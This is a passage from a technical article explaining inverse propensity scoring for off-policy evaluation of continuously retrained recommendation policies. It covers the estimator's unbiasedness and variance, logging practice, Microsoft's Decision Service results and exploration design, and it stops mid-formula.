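# Off-policy evaluation with inverse propensity scoring in continuously updated decision systems: the estimator, its variance, and its use to gate deployment

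## The problem: judging a policy that has not yet been run

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. The need arises wherever software scores the outcomes of a choice it makes repeatedly, such as which news story to put at the top of a page, which advertisement to display, or how long to wait before restarting an unresponsive server. Many such systems retrain on their own records, some every few minutes, and each retraining yields a new rule that may be better or worse than the one in use. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the most basic method of off-policy evaluation, estimates the new rule's performance by reweighting the recorded outcomes according to how likely the old rule was to make each recorded choice.

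### A page with ten stories

A news site puts one of ten stories at the top of its page each time someone visits. The *context* is the information the site has at that moment, such as the visitor's location and reading history. The ten stories are the *actions*. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each context. For example, a rule that always picks the story with the highest predicted click rate is a policy that gives that story probability 1.

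Researchers call this arrangement a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, whose player finds out what the chosen arm pays and nothing about the others. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the standard formal version. Contexts $x$ arrive as independent draws from a fixed distribution, the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, and the reward $r$, between 0 and 1, depends on $x$, on $a$ and possibly on chance. The *policy value* is the average reward a policy would earn if it made all the choices:

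$$V(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mathbf{E}[r \mid x, a]$$

For the news page, this is the expected number of clicks per visit. The definition assumes that today's choice does not alter tomorrow's contexts. That assumption is mostly harmless for a headline, but much less so for a course of medical treatment, where each dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision.

Some invented numbers will be useful. Suppose half the visits come from football followers and half from everyone else, with these click rates:

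| | Match report | Election story | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football followers | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Other visitors | 2% | 10% | 4% |

The policy in service shows the election story in nine visits out of ten. In the rest, it deliberately picks one of the ten stories at random, which is called *exploration*, so the election story appears with probability 0.91 and every other story with probability 0.01. This policy, including its exploration, is the *logging policy* because it makes the choices recorded in the log. Its value is 7.3 clicks per hundred visits. An engineer proposes a *candidate policy* that shows the match report to football followers and the election story to everyone else. Its value is 15 clicks per hundred visits. However, the people at the site have only the log, not the table.

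### What the log leaves out

The log holds one record per visit, with the context, the story displayed and whether the visitor clicked. It holds nothing about the other nine stories. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) call this partial feedback in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, which describes a Microsoft service for running such systems. They contrast it with ordinary supervised learning, where a single correct label ("dog") is enough to grade every answer a classifier might have given.

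Records of past decisions usually don't show what would have happened under other choices, but Microsoft's Azure cloud offers a rare exception. Azure has to decide how many minutes to wait for an unresponsive virtual machine before moving the work off it. The old rule always waited ten minutes, so the records showed what would have happened under any shorter wait, and the engineers could estimate a 19% cut in wasted time without trying anything live. Once a new rule starts giving up after two minutes, though, the records no longer show whether the machine would have recovered in the third.

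A longer log does not supply the missing outcomes. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) proves this with a small example. There are two equally common kinds of visitor and two stories. The logging policy always shows story A to the first kind and story B to the second, and the candidate policy does the reverse.

| Visitor | Logged story | Logged reward | Other story's reward in world 1 | Other story's reward in world 2 |
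|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second kind | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both worlds generate the same log, with each story making up half of it, so no calculation on the log can tell them apart. But the candidate is worth 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, the lowest and highest possible values. To distinguish such cases, the logging policy has to show each story to the visitors for whom the candidate would choose it, and showing every story often doesn't guarantee this.

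Exploration supplies those records. If the logging policy occasionally shows each kind of visitor the story it would normally withhold, the two worlds soon produce different logs. Exploration loses some clicks because many of the random choices are poor, but operators have been willing to lose a good many. Agarwal and colleagues report that on Microsoft's MSN home page, the default setting was a random choice in 33% of decisions.

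### Averaging the log, or modelling it

The average reward in the log, about 7.3% on the ten-story page, is a good estimate of the logging policy's value but not of the candidate's.

In the example, keeping only the records where the logged story matches the candidate's choice still underestimates the candidate's click rate. These records make up 46% of the log, and their click rate is 10.1%, a third below the candidate's true 15%. The logging policy showed the match report to hardly any football followers and the election story to nearly all other visitors, so about 99% of the matching records come from the half of the audience that clicks less. IPS is designed to correct this imbalance.

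Comparing actions by their average reward fails for the same reason. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, illustrate this with an old medical comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. The less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Yet surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had tended to reserve it for large stones, which are harder to treat. The same reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, appeared in advertising data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Users clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the system rated the top one highly (7.5% against 6.2%). But when the researchers split the pages by the system's rating of the second advertisement, users in both groups clicked it less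 often when the top one was rated highly. Splitting the data helps only if the analyst has found every hidden influence, which nobody can establish from such a log. Choosing actions at random avoids the difficulty, because a random choice does not depend on hidden influences.

The other shortcut is to fit a *reward model*, a predictor $\hat r(x,a)$ of the reward of any action in any context, and use its predictions where the log has no outcome. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. Over $n$ logged contexts, the estimate for a candidate $\pi$ is

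$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x_k)\, \hat r(x_k, a)$$

This works if the model is accurate, but the model is most accurate for the actions the logging policy chose often. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, imagine a log with a million showings of one action and a hundred of another. A fitting procedure that has to trade errors on one against errors on the other will predict outcomes well for the common action and poorly for the rare one, yet the candidate policy may choose the rare one everywhere.

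Using the model to choose actions also may not correct its mistakes. *Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization* (Langford, 2017) gives an example with two contexts and two actions. The deployed policy always takes action 1 in the first context, for a reward of 0.8, and action 2 in the second, for a reward of 0.2. The model predicts 0.5 for each of the two untried combinations. Because 0.5 is higher than 0.2, the system switches to action 1 in the second context, observes a reward of 0.3, and refits the model. The model now predicts 0.514 for action 2 in the first context, where the true reward is 1. Because 0.514 is lower than 0.8, the system never tries that action there. Langford writes that the direct method is "often used by people who don't know what they are doing", though he grants it some value alongside careful exploration.

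The size of the errors matters as much as their direction, because a candidate in a mature system is usually only slightly better than the policy it replaces. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) judge in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics in Search Engines* that the prediction errors of the best click models are probably much larger than the improvements a well-tuned search engine still makes. A reward model with errors that large cannot rank the candidates, even if it predicts clicks fairly well overall.

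### Testing on live visitors

The dependable way to learn a policy's value is to run it. In an A/B test, the operator randomly splits users into two groups, serves one with the *baseline policy* (the policy a candidate must beat, usually the one in service) and the other with the candidate, and compares their average rewards after some days or weeks. Random assignment evens out hidden differences between users. A significance test then shows whether chance could easily account for the difference in rewards.

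Experiments are routine at large companies. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, estimates that any platform with over ten million monthly users runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

Traffic limits how many candidates an operator can test this way. To detect a rise in click rate from 5% to 5.25%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise, each group needs roughly 120,000 visits. The media site Complex, an early user of the Microsoft service, had about 35,000 recommendation events a day, so one such comparison would have taken all of the site's traffic for a week. Preparation takes even longer. Bottou and colleagues point out that a live test requires a complete implementation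 of the change, and practitioners interviewed for *AgentA/B* (2025) said that going from first idea to final decision takes three months to over a year, with teams competing for users to test on.

If the candidate is bad, the people in the second group get the bad policy for as long as the test runs, and Langford and colleagues note that the lost revenue grows in proportion to the number of candidates a company wants to try. Collecting an exploration log has a cost too, but only once, because the operator can reuse the records for any number of candidates. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies from one log takes as much data as 21 A/B tests, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The number of records needed in practice also depends on how much the system explores.

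Even an A/B test measures only the chosen reward, and only for as long as it runs. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Most of the effect came from removing the terms against clickbait and ad farms. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. Still, an estimate computed from a log of clicks has the same limit, which better statistics cannot remove.

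### A loop faster than its tests

Agarwal and colleagues describe a continuously updated system as a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn, deploy. The system chooses a story with some randomness. It records the context, the choice and the probability of that choice, and adds the reward when it arrives. A learning algorithm fits a new policy to the records. The system then deploys the new policy, which generates the next set of records.

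Each policy shapes the data that trains its successor. Without exploration, the system keeps collecting data on the actions it already favors. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, which announced Microsoft's service, reports that attempts to build learning systems without allowing for this bias "fail near-universally". The systems may become very good at predicting what the page showed, and therefore what people clicked, but no good at finding what it should show.

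A policy for recommending news goes out of date quickly. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and did not update it, it earned 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained policy on the second day and 46% as many on the third, so MSN deployed a new model every five minutes. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which continually trains its model for live-stream advertisements and periodically sends the updated parameters to the serving machines. The model serves more than 400 million daily users. Using data from ByteDance, Yu, Chen and colleagues found in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) that recommendation accuracy fell quickly between updates and recovered sharply after each one. They cite industry evidence that delays of more than five minutes measurably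 reduce engagement.

A site that trains a new model every five minutes produces 288 policies a day, or 4,032 during a two-week A/B test, so any policy that entered the test would be long out of date by the end. A live test can still show whether the learning system as a whole beats the alternative. MSN ran such a test for two weeks before adopting the system and measured over 25% more clicks than with the editors' ordering on one segment of the page. This is good evidence about the procedure that produces the policies, but much weaker evidence about any single policy, which may have been trained after a logging fault or an hour of strange traffic.

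The operator therefore has to use the log to judge each candidate before deploying it. This means estimating the candidate's value, working out how far off that estimate could be, and deciding whether the candidate may replace the baseline. The decision needs its own rule because a candidate can look better on average even when the risk that it is worse than the baseline is higher than the operator will accept.

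### Origins

The idea behind IPS comes from survey sampling. Survey statisticians often draw samples with unequal probabilities, for example by taking large farms more often than small ones. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed that dividing each sampled value by the probability that its unit enters the sample, then adding up the results, gives an unbiased estimate of the population total. A logged decision is a sample in the same sense, because ten stories could each have earned some reward and the site drew one of them with a probability it can record.

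The move to web logs came between about 2008 and 2013, much of it at Yahoo! and Microsoft. The early work used logs in which nobody had randomised the actions on purpose. Langford and colleagues showed that an analyst can still evaluate a new policy if the old one chose its actions without regard to the context. Strehl and colleagues treated a system that showed one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday as if it had chosen between them at random, and estimated the missing probabilities from the log.

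Yahoo! deliberately randomised a share of its front-page traffic. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used more than 33 million logged events to estimate offline that a personalised algorithm would draw 12.5% more clicks than one that ignored context. A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), proved that estimates from such random traffic are unbiased given a long enough log, and compared them with live results. At Bing, Bottou and colleagues then framed the problem as a causal question, asking how the system would have performed over the logged period if some part of it had behaved differently.

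## Computing the estimate from logged choices

The ten-story page showed the match report to only one football follower in a hundred. The candidate would show it to all of them, so each record of a football follower who was shown the report has to count for a hundred. IPS therefore divides the reward in each record by the *propensity*, the logging policy's probability of choosing the action it took. A record counts as zero if the candidate would not have shown the story that the logging policy showed.

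For a candidate that always picks a single action $\pi(x)$ in context $x$, the estimate from $n$ records is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_k)=a_k]}{p_k}\, r_k$$

Record $k$ contains the context $x_k$, the logged action $a_k$, its propensity $p_k$ and the reward $r_k$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the candidate's choice matches the logged action and 0 otherwise. The divisor $n$ is the total number of records, including those where the candidate's choice differs from the logged action.

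Of 10,000 typical visits to the page, 5,000 come from football followers, of whom 50 see the match report and 10 click on it. Of the 5,000 other visitors, 4,550 see the election story and 455 click on it. Each click on the match report is weighted by 1/0.01, or 100, and each click on the election story by 1/0.91, so the weighted clicks total 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. Dividing by the 10,000 visits gives a click rate of 15%, which is the candidate's true value, whereas the unweighted click rate in the matching records was 10.1%. But ten clicks contribute two thirds of the estimate, so a few more or fewer would change it substantially.

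If the candidate itself makes random choices, its probability of the logged action replaces the indicator:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi(a_k \mid x_k)}{p_k}$$

The ratio $w_k$ is the *importance weight*. When the candidate and logging policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the plain average of the logged outcomes.

The second formula matters because a candidate will usually explore in service too. Suppose the engineer's candidate goes live with the same 10% of random choices as the old policy. A football follower who saw the match report now gets a weight of 0.91/0.01, or 91, and one who saw the election story gets 0.01/0.91, or about 0.01. The candidate's value falls from 15 clicks per hundred visits to 14. *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, a tutorial by maxpagels for the open-source learning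 library Vowpal Wabbit, points out that its estimates describe a candidate running with no exploration. The average reward in the log does include exploration, so comparing the two is biased in the candidate's favor.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average, over all the logs that the same process could have produced, equals the true value. Langford gives a small example with two actions, worth 0.5 and 1, which the logging policy takes with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. For a candidate that always takes the first action, a record contributes 0.5 ÷ 1/4 = 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. For a candidate that always takes the second, a record contributes 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. Both averages equal the true values, although no single record's contribution does, and 2 and 4/3 exceed the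 largest possible reward.

The general proof, which Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, set out in their lecture notes, needs to consider only one record. If every record has the expected value $V(\pi)$, so does their average. Write $\mu(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the logging policy really gives action $a$, and $p(a \mid x)$ for the probability it writes in the log. A context arrives, the logging policy draws an action, and a reward follows. Taking expectations in that order gives

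$$\mathbf{E}[w r] = \mathbf{E}_x \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}\, \mathbf{E}[r \mid x, a]$$

If the log is accurate, $p$ equals $\mu$ and the two cancel:

$$\mathbf{E}[w r] = \mathbf{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mathbf{E}[r \mid x, a] = V(\pi)$$

The cancellation depends on correct propensities. If the log gives 0.1 for an action that really had probability 0.2, every reward from that action counts double.

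It also depends on *overlap*, the condition that the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. An action with $\mu(a \mid x) = 0$ never enters the log, so its term is missing from the sum, which amounts to setting its reward to zero. Overlap still holds if the logging policy takes actions that the candidate never would, though those records are wasted.

The last equality relies on the assumption of a stable environment. The expectations over contexts and rewards are those of the period when the log was collected, so the estimate is of what the candidate would have earned then. Agarwal and Kakade note that it predicts future rewards only if contexts keep arriving from the same distribution and earning rewards in the same way. In *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, a version of the paper on Microsoft's service, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) accept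 that real applications are stable only for a while. They call the interval over which expected rewards don't change much the "stationarity timescale".

None of these steps requires a model of what visitors like. The logging policy can also change between records, even in response to earlier ones, because the argument applies to each record separately. The method therefore works for a site that replaces its policy every five minutes, as long as each record includes the propensity under the policy in use when the choice was made.

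The proof treats the candidate policy $\pi$ as fixed before the records arrive, but a policy trained on the same records has already fit their random variation. The tutorial therefore trains its candidate on the oldest two thirds of a log and evaluates it on the rest. If the candidate will keep learning after deployment, the tutorial recommends progressive validation, which scores the learner on each record before letting it learn from that record. The result then describes the learning procedure rather than any single policy.

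### The average weight should be 1

If every reward were 1, every policy would have a value of 1. Putting $r = 1$ into the proof gives

$$\mathbf{E}[w] = \mathbf{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) = 1$$

because the candidate's probabilities add up to 1 in each context. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, treat this identity as one of the building blocks of off-policy estimators. In the 10,000 typical visits, the 50 matching records from football followers have a total weight of 5,000, as do the 4,550 from other visitors, so the average is exactly 1.

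The analyst can check the average weight before any clicks come in, because the check doesn't use rewards. If the logging policy had never shown the match report to football followers, the average weight would be about 0.5, and the estimate would be 5 clicks per hundred visits instead of 15. In a large log, an average far from 1 suggests wrong propensities or missing overlap. An average close to 1 is weaker evidence that the propensities and overlap are adequate, since errors on different actions can cancel.

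### Six visits by hand

In a small log, the average weight can be far from 1 by chance, which makes the estimate less accurate. For example, a log might record six visits to a page with two stories, where the logging policy shows its preferred story with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The candidate agrees with the logged choice on visits 1, 3, 5 and 6.

| Visit | Propensity | Candidate agrees | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward | Estimate so far |
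|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Yes | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Yes | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 0.8 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.2 | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.8 | Yes | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |

The last column sums to 6.25, and dividing by the six visits gives an IPS estimate of 1.04 clicks per visit. No policy can achieve that rate, because the largest possible reward is 1. On these visits, the candidate would have had two clicks from the four where it agreed with the log and at most two more from the other two, for a rate between 0.33 and 0.67.

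The problem is the weights of 5. On visits 2 to 5, the candidate policy chose the story that the logging policy shows with probability 0.2. Four such visits produce 0.8 matching records on average, but this log has two. Two or more matches occur in 18% of such logs, so this one isn't especially unusual. The average weight is 12.5/6, or 2.08, about twice its expected value of 1.

The visits that ended without a click, 5 and 6, have a total weight of 6.25, so IPS also estimates the candidate's non-click rate at 1.04. A policy's click and non-click rates must add up to 1, but these estimates add up to 2.08, the average weight. Dividing by the total weight instead of by $n$ would make them add up to 1 but introduce a little bias.

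An average weight that is too low can be just as misleading, as the data in maxpagels's tutorial illustrate. The tutorial scores costs, so lower is better, and every propensity is 0.5. Its candidate policy chooses action 1 on all eight test records, but the log contains action 1 only once, at the highest possible cost of 1. IPS divides that cost by 0.5 and averages over the eight records, which gives 0.25. The candidate therefore looks far better than the production policy, whose average cost is 0.625. But the average weight is only 0.25, so IPS in effect counts three quarters of the candidate's decisions as having zero cost. The tutorial warns that its toy log is far too small for a reliable estimate.

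Logs of a few thousand records can be useful if the exploration is generous. In *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues tested IPS on Azure's records of unresponsive machines, where they knew the outcome of every shorter wait. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per decision, computed the estimate and compared it with the truth, repeating this a thousand times. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8% and 95% of the errors were below 20%. That was accurate enough to establish that the new policy beat the old one, because the gap between them was large.

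### One log, many candidates

Each record adds one term to the sum, so a program only has to keep a running estimate and a count. When record $n$ arrives, it computes

$$\hat V_n = \hat V_{n-1} + \frac{w_n r_n - \hat V_{n-1}}{n}$$

and can discard the record as far as that candidate is concerned. The work grows in proportion to the length of the log, and the storage does not grow at all. Agarwal and colleagues used this to follow a policy as it learned from scratch on a replayed day of MSN traffic, with estimates that were on average less than ten seconds behind the visits. The policy overtook the editors' ordering after about 65,000 visits, which is about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests per second, and was 42% ahead by the end of the day.

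Scoring a second candidate policy takes a second running estimate but no new data. In an A/B test, a visit counts only for the policy that served it, even if the rival policy would have shown the same story. As Lecuyer and colleagues put it, an A/B test randomises over policies, whereas an exploration log randomises over actions, so a record can help evaluate every policy that would have taken the logged action. With ten stories and ten kinds of visitor, there are ten billion ways to assign one story to each kind, and each record matches the choice made by a billion of them. Microsoft Research's *Multiworld Testing* emphasises that these policies need not exist when the data are collected, so an engineer can evaluate a new policy on an old log.

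Agarwal and colleagues put a number on the advantage. Suppose an operator has $N$ visits with which to evaluate $K$ policies, and the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, IPS yields confidence intervals (ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability) for all $K$ policies at once, with a width of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{\epsilon N}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

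where $C$ is a small constant. If the operator splits the same visits among $K$ live tests, each policy gets only $N/K$ of them and the width becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C K}{N}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, going from a thousand policies to a million widens the IPS intervals by about 30% but makes the A/B intervals about 41 times as wide, because the A/B intervals have an extra factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

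By these formulas, the log needs less data than A/B tests only when $K$ exceeds $1/\epsilon$, which is 100 policies on the ten-story page. A site with 288 new policies a day would need about a third as much data with IPS as with live tests. The comparison assumes that each live test ignores visits from the other tests, though it could use them. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Practical Improvements of A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, apply off-policy estimators to the A/B test itself and report much less noise when the two systems being compared behave alike.

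The paper on Microsoft's service claims that a billion policies can be evaluated with the data of 21 A/B tests, but it gives no derivation. The figure of 21 is probably the natural logarithm of a billion, 20.7, rounded up, without the $1/\epsilon$ factor for exploration. With that factor included and $\delta = 0.05$, a billion policies need as much data as $7.9/\epsilon$ tests of a single policy. That is about 790 tests on the ten-story page and about 480 on MSN, where 33% of choices are random and there are around 20 articles. To get 21, every action would need a probability of about 0.38, which is possible only with two actions. The paper's figure is too favourable, but its argument still holds because 790 tests are very few compared with a billion.

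The IPS estimate is valid only if the logging policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every context and one decision does not affect the next. Lecuyer and colleagues found IPS estimates misleading for a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, because each request slows down the server that receives it.

The interval width also has to suit the decision. In Lecuyer and colleagues' calculation for a million policies and $\epsilon = 0.04$, doubling the log from 1.7 million to 3.4 million records reduces the error by less than 0.01. They regard an error below 0.05 as good enough for rewards between 0 and 1. An operator trying to detect a rise in click rate from 5% to 5.25% needs an error of 0.0025, which is twenty times smaller and, by the same formula, requires 400 times as many records.

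## Recording data the estimate can trust

IPS weights each reward using a probability taken from the log, so an error in the log leads to an error in the estimate. A larger log reduces the estimate's variance but doesn't remove that error. A usable record of one visit to the ten-story page needs six entries.

| Entry | On the ten-story page | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Location, reading history, stories available | Storing a pointer to a profile that later changes |
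| Action | The story shown | Storing an editor's substitute beside the policy's probability |
| Propensity | 0.01 for the match report | Passing it to the learner as a feature |
| Reward | 1 for a click, 0 for none | Accepting fast clicks before slow ones |
| Policy identifier | The number of the model in use | Leaving it out, so nobody can repeat the choice |
| Event key | A unique number for the visit | Losing it, so the click matches no record |

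The system should log everything except the reward when it makes each decision. Agarwal and colleagues learned this from their own deployments. On MSN, separate processes update each user's browsing history, so a history retrieved later may differ from the one the policy saw. MSN's editors also lock breaking news in place, which can override the policy's choice, and pipelines commonly log the story that was finally shown with the probability of the story the policy picked.

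Suppose the editors of the ten-story page put the match report on top in a random tenth of visits, but the log records the probability of the story the policy had drawn. The estimate for the engineer's candidate rises from 15 clicks per hundred visits to 23.5. Nearly all of the error comes from the few overridden visits in which the policy had drawn a story that it picks with 1% probability, because each click on the match report in those visits counts as a hundred clicks.

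Filters applied after the policy's selection cause the same problem. London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, give the example of a guardrail that rejects adult content for minors. Removing ineligible stories before the draw is safer, because the recorded probability then describes what the visitor sees. For cases where the application can't tell whether the visitor will see the choice, Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* describes "inactive events", which the application can later discard without affecting the model. Personalizer was a later commercial service of the same kind, with a retirement date of 1 October 2026.

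### Microsoft's Decision Service

Microsoft's Decision Service, described by Agarwal and colleagues, builds these rules into its components. When a visitor arrives, the *client library*, code the site calls to make a choice, gives each available story a probability and draws one accordingly. It sends the context, action and propensity to the *join service* under the event key. The click arrives separately, often directly from the visitor's browser, and the join service uses the key to match it to the decision. The *online learner* trains on the joined records and regularly saves a policy to the *store*, where the client library fetches it. The store also keeps the records for offline evaluation.

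None of this slows the page much. A decision took 0.2 milliseconds on average in tests with MSN data. The service increased processor use per request on MSN by 4.9%.

Engineers can reproduce each random draw, although visitors can't predict it. The client library uses a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value into random-looking numbers. It sets the starting value from the event key and an application identifier, and uses each generator for only one decision. Anyone with the record and the stored policy can therefore rerun the decision and check the propensity. The learner also saves the order in which it processed the records, so an engineer can retrain the same policy step by step. The designers used this to trace a bad MSN model to a bug in the learning library, Vowpal Wabbit. The bug had reset the permitted range of predictions to one that didn't fit the actual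 rewards.

### Waiting for the reward

A click can arrive within seconds, but the system has to wait to establish that there was none. If the learner processed each click on arrival, it would receive successes before failures, and clickbait would look better than a story people take longer to open. The join service therefore holds every record for the same fixed time and assigns a default reward, such as 0, if nothing has arrived by then. MSN waits ten minutes and deploys a new model every five minutes, so even its newest policy was trained without the last ten minutes of traffic.

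Ten minutes is long enough to wait for the response to a headline, but a purchase or a booking may come weeks after the message that prompted it. Teams then usually train on a faster substitute, such as an early click. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) simulated a case in which the substitute correlated well with the real outcome across individual events (+0.77) but ranked the actions in exactly the reverse order. A policy that maximised the substitute did 50% worse than random choice. Correct propensities don't prevent this, because IPS would accurately estimate the substitute rather than the real outcome. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing the average substitute and the average real outcome for each action before trusting any estimate. This comparison is weak evidence when there are only a few actions. On their own notification system, which has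 five, the correlation between the two averages was −0.80, but with a wide interval.

### Results on three sites

Besides MSN, Complex used the service to recommend videos and news articles, and TrackRevenue used it to choose landing pages for advertisements inside apps.

| Deployment | Compared with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| MSN, "Slate" segment | Editors' ordering | Over 25% more clicks |
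| MSN, "Panel" segment | Editors' ordering | 5.3% more clicks |
| Complex | Editors' choice | Over 30% |
| TrackRevenue | A bandit that explored but ignored context | 18% more revenue |

Agarwal and Langford put the rise in MSN's clicks at 26%. The Panel's 5.3% rise matters more than its size suggests, because the Panel gets ten times the Slate's traffic. MSN's visits per user and average session length also held steady or improved, which suggests that the extra clicks didn't reduce longer-term use. TrackRevenue's result best isolates the value of context, because its old system already explored.

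The table does not show how much these improvements varied from day to day. They ranged from 18% to 55% on MSN and from 7% to 112% on Complex, which has far less traffic. The paper's introduction gives a range of 14–25% for the deployments as a group, which doesn't match its account of Complex.

### Five faults, injected on purpose

The improvements show that the whole loop works, but not how much the careful logging contributes. To measure that, Agarwal and colleagues took a day of MSN data and randomly assigned 80% of it to training and 20% to testing, keeping the records in time order. They introduced one fault at a time into the training data, trained a policy on it, and compared the policy's estimated value on that data with its estimated value on the clean test data. With correct training data, the two estimates always agreed within 5%.

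| Fault | How they simulated it | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven reward delay | Moved clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3× |
| Wrong propensities | Overrode 10% of the logged actions | 3.0× |
| Decision used as a feature | Added a feature marking the chosen action | 8.7× |
| Modified feature | Replaced browsing history with default values in 20% of records | 1.2× |
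| Deleted feature | Removed users' demographic data | 2.4× |

In the delay experiment, the training estimate was the higher of the two, and the gap grew to 1.7× when the learner gave constant weight to new data, as it does at Complex.

The ten-story page shows how much a leaked decision can inflate the estimate. If a learner has access to the log's marker for the chosen story, its policy can pick that story every time and match every record. Each reward is then divided by its propensity, and the estimate becomes the sum of all ten stories' click rates. That sum is 50.5 clicks per hundred visits, although no policy can get more than 15. The policy has learned nothing about visitors, and the marker won't exist when the policy is used to choose stories.

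The experiment used clean test data, which live systems often lack. In a live system, the same pipeline usually writes both the training and test parts of the log, so an override that corrupts the training propensities will corrupt the test propensities too. The two estimates may then agree while both are wrong.

The average weight can expose some of these faults. In the leaked-decision example it would be 10 instead of 1. London and Joachims propose calculating it for two kinds of artificial candidate, and neither calculation needs the old logging policy. The first kind picks every action with equal probability. If the logging policy never shows the match report to football followers, this candidate's average weight should be about 0.95, since a tenth of the actions are missing for half the audience. The second kind always picks one particular action. For the match report, its average weight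 should be about 0.5, which is much easier to notice. In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, both tests almost always detected when the rarest action was unavailable in 10% of records. Running the second test for every action raises more false alarms. The artificial candidates also have to be fixed in advance, because training a policy on the log can move its average weight away from 1 even when the data are sound.

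### How much to explore, and where

Epsilon-greedy, the rule that MSN and the ten-story page both use, makes a share $\epsilon_0$ of choices uniformly at random. With $|A|$ actions, every action has a probability of at least

$$\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon_0}{|A|}$$

With ten stories and 10% exploration, each story has at least a 1% chance of being shown, which is the minimum used so far. This caps the importance weights at 100 and so limits how noisy the estimate can be.

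Each exploratory visit loses, on average, the difference between the policy's click rate and that of random choice. On the ten-story page a random story gets about 5 clicks per hundred visits, so the engineer's candidate would lose about 3.3 clicks per hundred visits at MSN's exploration rate of 33%, against 1 at the page's own 10%. But the interval formula for IPS depends on $\epsilon N$, so a site that explores 3.3 times as much needs only 1/3.3 as many visits for the same width, and it gives up the same number of clicks to get there. More exploration reaches that width sooner, which matters a lot to a site whose policy will be stale by tomorrow. In its guidance for Personalizer, Microsoft calls the setting a business decision and warns against both extremes, because at zero the model stagnates and at 100% visitors get no benefit from what it has learned.

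*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) proves that uniform exploration is the safest choice only for an operator who knows nothing about the rewards or about the policies to be evaluated. Most operators know something about both. In the paper's simulation with 10,000 actions, the candidate policy chose evenly among the ten best. A logging policy that chose evenly among the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards needed only 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 uniform records. Nearly all the uniform records were of actions the candidate would never take.

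If the operator knows the candidate $\pi$ and each action's chance $q(a,x)$ of earning a reward of 1, the logging policy with the smallest error is

$$\mu(a \mid x) \propto \pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{q(a,x)}$$

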